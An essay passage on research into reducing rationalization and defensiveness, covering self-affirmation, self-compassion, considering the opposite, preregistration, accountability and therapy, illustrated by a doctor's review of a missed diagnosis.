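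The eight teams say they may have applied the exercise badly, or their participants may not have felt threatened enough. Affirmation does seem to improve people's opinion of themselves, at least briefly. In a 2026 experiment with 180 students, reported in *Re-Examining the Link Between Grandiose Narcissism, Self-Esteem and the Processing of Negative Status-Related Information*, those who did the exercise felt more competent than a control group (*d* = 0.71). Feeling better about themselves may not be enough to make people reconsider their politics.

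One fairly large experiment found a modest benefit from self-affirmation. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023) had 303 people discuss university tuition fees in small groups, each with a planted member who kept disagreeing. Linguists who didn't know who had done the self-affirmation exercise scored speakers higher for engaging with others ("okay but") and lower for words such as "obviously". Speakers who had done the exercise scored higher (*d* = 0.27), but the researchers had assigned whole groups to it, and once they allowed for this, the result was only just statistically significant. These speakers also found the arguments for the fees no more persuasive than the other participants did, so the exercise may have made them more polite without making them more open to persuasion.

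### Affirmation and owning up

In two experiments, the psychologist Karina Schumann asked people to remember an unresolved conflict in which they had been at fault and write what they would say to the person they had hurt. Observers counted the parts of a full apology, such as admitting fault and offering to put things right, as well as justifications, excuses, and attempts to play down the harm or blame the victim. In both experiments, people who had first written about an important value apologized more fully and were less defensive. However, they didn't have to say their apologies to anyone.

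Gehman (2025), in *A Self-Affirmation Intervention For Responsible Parties in Restorative Justice*, studied restorative justice, in which offenders learn what harm they caused and agree to a contract to make amends. Gehman randomly assigned 116 offenders at nine centres to write for ten minutes about their values or about a neutral topic. Those who wrote about their values reported more empathy and felt more ready to carry out the contract. But they did not take more responsibility for the offence, and four months later they were no more likely to have completed the contract. A study of this size could miss a small effect. Smeenk (2022), in *Affirming Yourself as Imagined Offender*, a master's thesis, also found that self-affirmation had no effect on responsibility or willingness to apologize among 105 people who imagined having committed an offence.

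Reassurance from somebody else might work better. Michael Wenzel and his colleagues, in *The effects of moral/social identity threats and affirmations on psychological defensiveness* (2020), showed 143 meat eaters a documentary about meat production. According to Reynolds (2021), in *If we don't feel socially accepted, we get more defensive*, a chatbot then either reassured them about eating meat or criticized them for it. Those it reassured were more open about feeling guilty and more likely to donate to an animal rights organization. But this comparison doesn't show whether the reassurance or the criticism made the difference. The researchers also measured hidden guilt with a reaction-time test that many psychologists distrust.

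The timing and subject of an affirmation may matter too. The four experiments in *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (2010) suggest that it works only before a person has settled on a defence. In Schumann's second experiment, people did the exercise either before or after recalling the offence, but always before writing their apology, and the order made no difference. Ellen would therefore have to write about her friends before she thought of the trains, and she wouldn't yet know that she needed to.

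Affirming a value that people have just violated can make them rationalize more. In *When bad things happen to good feedback*, students wrote essays against more funding for services for disabled people. Students who were then told they were compassionate changed their opinions to match the essay more than those who got no feedback, presumably because the praise reminded them of the standard they had broken. Students praised for something unrelated changed their opinions less than those who got no feedback. Colin, who took £600 from his football club, should probably not write about honesty. Writing about his family might be no better, since keeping his children warm is one of his excuses.

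### Self-compassion

Self-compassion means treating oneself kindly after a failure, accepting that everyone makes mistakes, and facing the unpleasant feelings without exaggerating or denying them. Vazeou-Nieuwenhuis and Schumann (2018), in *Self-compassionate and apologetic?*, point out that self-compassion could make people more or less willing to apologize. A person who doesn't feel crushed by a mistake has less reason to hide it, but she may also forgive herself so easily that she sees no need to apologize.

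They surveyed 1,272 American students and found some support for the more hopeful possibility. Students who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of self-compassion scored 0.40 points higher on a seven-point scale of willingness to apologize. The more self-compassionate students were less prone to shame (feeling bad about themselves or hiding after doing wrong), but about equally prone to guilt over what they had done. However, the students rated themselves on everything, so someone who likes to appear mature could score high on both scales. The researchers estimate that the reduced tendency to hide explains only about a sixth of the link between self-compassion and willingness to apologize.

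Experiments can show more about cause. Breines and Chen (2012), in *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation*, asked 91 students to describe something they had recently done wrong and still felt bad about, most often cheating, lying or hurting someone close. Some then wrote to themselves about it with kindness and understanding, some wrote about their own good qualities, and others described a hobby. In another experiment, 86 students did badly on a hard vocabulary test and could then study for a second one. Some read that many students find such tests difficult and that they shouldn't be too hard on themselves. Others read that they must be intelligent to have got into Berkeley, and the rest read no message.

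| Group | Wish to make amends and not do it again (1 to 7) | Seconds spent studying for the second test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-compassion | 4.97 | 306.5 |
| Self-esteem | 4.11 | 229.9 |
| Hobby, or no message | 4.36 | 203.2 |

The difference between the self-compassion and hobby groups is a *d* of about 0.55, but with 31 people in each group the confidence interval runs from about 0 to 1.1. The students also reported only their intentions. The second experiment measured behaviour, but the extra studying didn't clearly improve the students' scores. In both experiments, boosting self-esteem worked less well than self-compassion, though the difference was not statistically significant in the second. Breines and Chen also mention a 2007 study by Mark Leary and his colleagues, in which self-compassion made people more willing to admit their part in what had gone wrong. That is closer to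 the opposite of rationalizing, but it is a single study.

Breines and Chen studied wrongs that people already felt guilty about, and doubt that self-compassion would help with others. This is a serious limit, because someone whose excuse has worked doesn't feel guilty. If Dana were told to be kind to herself about the extra $19, she would probably agree that it was nothing to worry about. The thought that everyone makes mistakes resembles her excuse that almost everyone keeps the money. Toussaint et al. (2025), in *The self-compassionate path to self-forgiveness*, warn that self-compassion can relieve people of self-blame without making them more accountable. Self-compassion is most likely to help people who know that they did something wrong and can't bear to think about it.

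### Considering the opposite

Someone who feels secure can still look only for evidence on one side. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy for this by repeating the death penalty experiment with new instructions. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given a study the same rating if its results had supported the other side.

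Students who had been told to be unbiased still favoured the study that agreed with them, but students who imagined the opposite result didn't. This makes sense if people already believe they are being fair, because telling them to be fair then gives them nothing new to do. Imagining the opposite result gives them something specific to check, such as whether a small sample would still have bothered them.

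The experiment was small, and Lord and Lepper had also worked on the original 1979 study. They used the same unreliable measure of opinion change in both. The result for the ratings is more trustworthy, but equal ratings aren't always ideal, since prior beliefs can be a good reason to suspect a hidden flaw. Considering the opposite works better for judging visible features, such as the number of participants.

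The method also works outside politics. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price that was too high or too low. The suggestion influenced the experts less if they had first thought of reasons why it might be wrong. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge reported a field test with 290 business students, some of whom had played a training game about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already thinks. In a business case, the trained students were 19 per cent less likely than untrained students to choose the inferior option, which seemed right only to someone who looked no further than the evidence offered.

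None of these people had anything to hide, but the driver with the squealing brakes doesn't want to know why they might be worn. If he asks himself, he may stop after one feeble reason. Asking for a long list can make things worse. Lawrence Sanna and his colleagues reported in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways a historical event might have turned out differently were surer that the outcome had been predictable than people who had to think of two. They apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there weren't many. The driver would do better to look for two good reasons, or to ask the mechanic.

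### Deciding what counts beforehand

A person can also decide what counts as a good reason before finding out whom it favours. In 2005 Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose a police chief. Some applicants had street experience and others had a better education. People gave more importance to whichever quality the male applicant had, which let them justify preferring him. When they had to say which qualities mattered before learning about the applicants, they no longer favoured the man. The samples were small, and attitudes to women in the police have changed since, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

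Scientists now do something similar when they preregister a study. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. They found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. In 2021, Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with papers that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results. The first hypothesis held up in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of those accepted in advance.

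These comparisons are not experiments, so other causes may have contributed to the differences. Heart treatments were also improving, which made it harder for a new one to show an extra benefit, and scientists may preregister their riskier ideas. Still, the differences are very large. The comparisons don't show how many of the earlier scientists had fooled themselves, because some may have known they were choosing the outcome that looked best.

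Criteria are less useful if people write them after they know which answer they want. If Colin, the club's unpaid treasurer, wrote its borrowing rules in January, after his boiler broke, he would probably allow loans to people in his situation. He would do better to use rules the committee had written before then.

### Answering to other people

People might also reason more carefully if they know they will have to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that this helps only when people know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose opinion they can't guess. That person should also be well informed, want an accurate answer, and care more about how people decided than about how things turned out.

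These conditions matter because people who know what their audience thinks tend to agree with it. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger showed this in 1989 by asking people for their views on controversial subjects. Those who expected to explain themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted towards that person's view. Those who didn't know the listener's opinion thought of more objections to their own views. But people who had committed themselves to a view before learning they would have to explain it mostly thought of further reasons why they were right. If an accident inquiry begins by asking a nurse to defend what she did, she may therefore give a more elaborate excuse.

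The most recent evidence is discouraging. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) studied people's tendency to think better of a wrongdoer whose actions benefit them. Across three preregistered studies with 2,239 people, telling participants that they would be accountable for their judgements didn't reduce the bias. The researchers suggest that accountability may need real scrutiny or consequences to work. In another preregistered study, of 668 people, teaching participants about the bias removed it. But participants who have just read about a bias can easily guess what the researchers hope to see, and these participants were judging someone else's behaviour rather than their own.

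### Arguing with people who disagree

Other people can also find the flaws that a person misses in her own reasons. David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a well-known logic puzzle in 1998. Only 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. Some groups got it right even though no member had started with the right answer.

People seem to judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier had participants solve reasoning problems and justify their answers. Using a trick like the one with the photographs, they then presented one of each participant's own arguments as another person's. More than half of those who didn't notice the switch rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. So people can find the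 faults in their own reasons but don't look very hard.

Discussion works well for logic puzzles because one group member can prove the answer to the others, and nobody minds much about having been wrong. It works less well when group members already agree. In 2005, researchers asked small groups from a liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from a conservative one, to discuss subjects such as climate change. Afterward, the groups' views were more extreme than their members' had been before. For the same reason, Colin would learn little from discussing his loan with two other unpaid treasurers.

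People may also rationalize less when the person who disagrees with them is friendly. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* proposes that people are more willing to change their minds when they feel accepted in a conversation, for much the same reason that self-affirmation is supposed to work. Researchers have seldom tested this directly.

### Pointing out a defence in therapy

When an excuse protects someone from a painful feeling, therapists usually address the excuse before the feeling. If a therapist told Ellen straight away that she envied Joan, Ellen would probably deny it and describe the trains in more detail. The psychoanalyst Ralph Greenson set out a slower procedure in a 1967 textbook.

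The therapist begins with something Ellen can check for herself, for instance that she has missed three of her sister Joan's invitations for three different practical reasons. They then look closely at one occasion, including what Ellen was doing when Joan rang and how she felt before she thought about the trains. She may remember that her stomach tightened when Joan mentioned the garden. The therapist waits until then to suggest, as a guess, that thinking about the trains spared her an unpleasant feeling. Ellen may have a better explanation, such as that she can't stand Joan's husband. If the guess seems right to her, they will probably have to go over it many times before she notices for herself when she is using practical reasons to avoid a feeling.

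Researchers know little about how well this technique works, but they have measured whether people's defences change during therapy. *Defense Mechanisms and Treatment Response in Depressed Inpatients* (de Roten, Djillali and colleagues, 2021) reports on 41 patients in a Swiss psychiatric hospital during a 12-session course of psychodynamic therapy. Trained raters scored transcripts of the second and second-to-last sessions. Overall defensive functioning, the average maturity of a patient's defences, improved by 0.73 standard deviations (interval 0.35 to 1.25), and it improved more in patients whose depression lifted substantially.

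The result for rationalization is much weaker. Disavowal defences, the group that includes it, fell by 0.24, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.65 to a rise of 0.22, so they may not have changed at all. de Roten and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which eight immature defences predicted how patients' depression would develop. Rationalization was one of the other immature defences, which were not linked to improvement.

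The researchers chose the 41 patients from those who had completed at least ten sessions, which left out people who had quit earlier. They didn't rate the defences of patients who received the hospital's usual care without the therapy, so the improvement could have come from medication, rest or time. Earlier studies had similar problems. In a pilot study of 12 people with recurrent depression, the defences most associated with depression became much less frequent after 20 sessions, but the gains had disappeared a year later. One group of patients with personality disorders showed no significant change in defences after a year. Defences have also changed during cognitive behavioural therapy, which doesn't rely on interpreting them, so people may rationalize less because they feel better.

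### Reviewing a missed diagnosis

Nadia, the doctor who blamed a missed blood clot on her patient's silence about his sore leg, could use these steps to review her mistake. She had sent him home with antibiotics for a chest infection. He came back two days later and survived, and she now has to write a report on what happened.

Before rereading her notes, she copies out the five steps in the hospital's guideline on breathless patients, so that she has a standard she didn't make up for the occasion. The guideline was written two years earlier, and its steps are to measure the pulse, measure the oxygen level, listen to the chest, ask about recent operations or long journeys, and ask about pain or swelling in the legs. She decides to count a step as done only if it is in the notes. The standard also protects her from being too harsh, because anyone who knows about the clot can easily think she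 should have guessed.

The notes show that she did the first three. The pulse was 112, which is fast, and she had put it down to fever. She can find no record of the questions about journeys or legs.

Nadia then considers the opposite by asking herself whether she would now call the examination thorough if the man really had had an infection. She decides that she would have called it a bit hurried. She also imagines that a colleague had written the notes and said that the patient never mentioned his leg. She would have asked the colleague whether he had asked about it.

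Before writing her explanation, Nadia takes the notes to Tom, a consultant who wasn't on duty that day. She chooses him over a close friend who she knows would tell her not to worry. She asks him to write down what he would have done, without telling him what she thinks went wrong. He says he would have asked about the legs. He also notices that she was seeing 14 patients an hour because two doctors were off sick. Nadia had left this out because it sounded like an excuse.

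Nadia had put off opening the notes for three days because she felt that a good doctor wouldn't have made this mistake. On the third evening she wrote herself a few kind lines, like those she would have sent a junior colleague. The evidence that this helps is weaker than the evidence for her other steps, but it took five minutes, and she opened the notes the next morning.

She writes in her report that she didn't ask about the man's legs, that she explained away a fast pulse, and that the department was two doctors short. She tells him the same when she visits him on the ward. He says his leg had hurt for a week, and that he hadn't mentioned it because he thought he had pulled a muscle.
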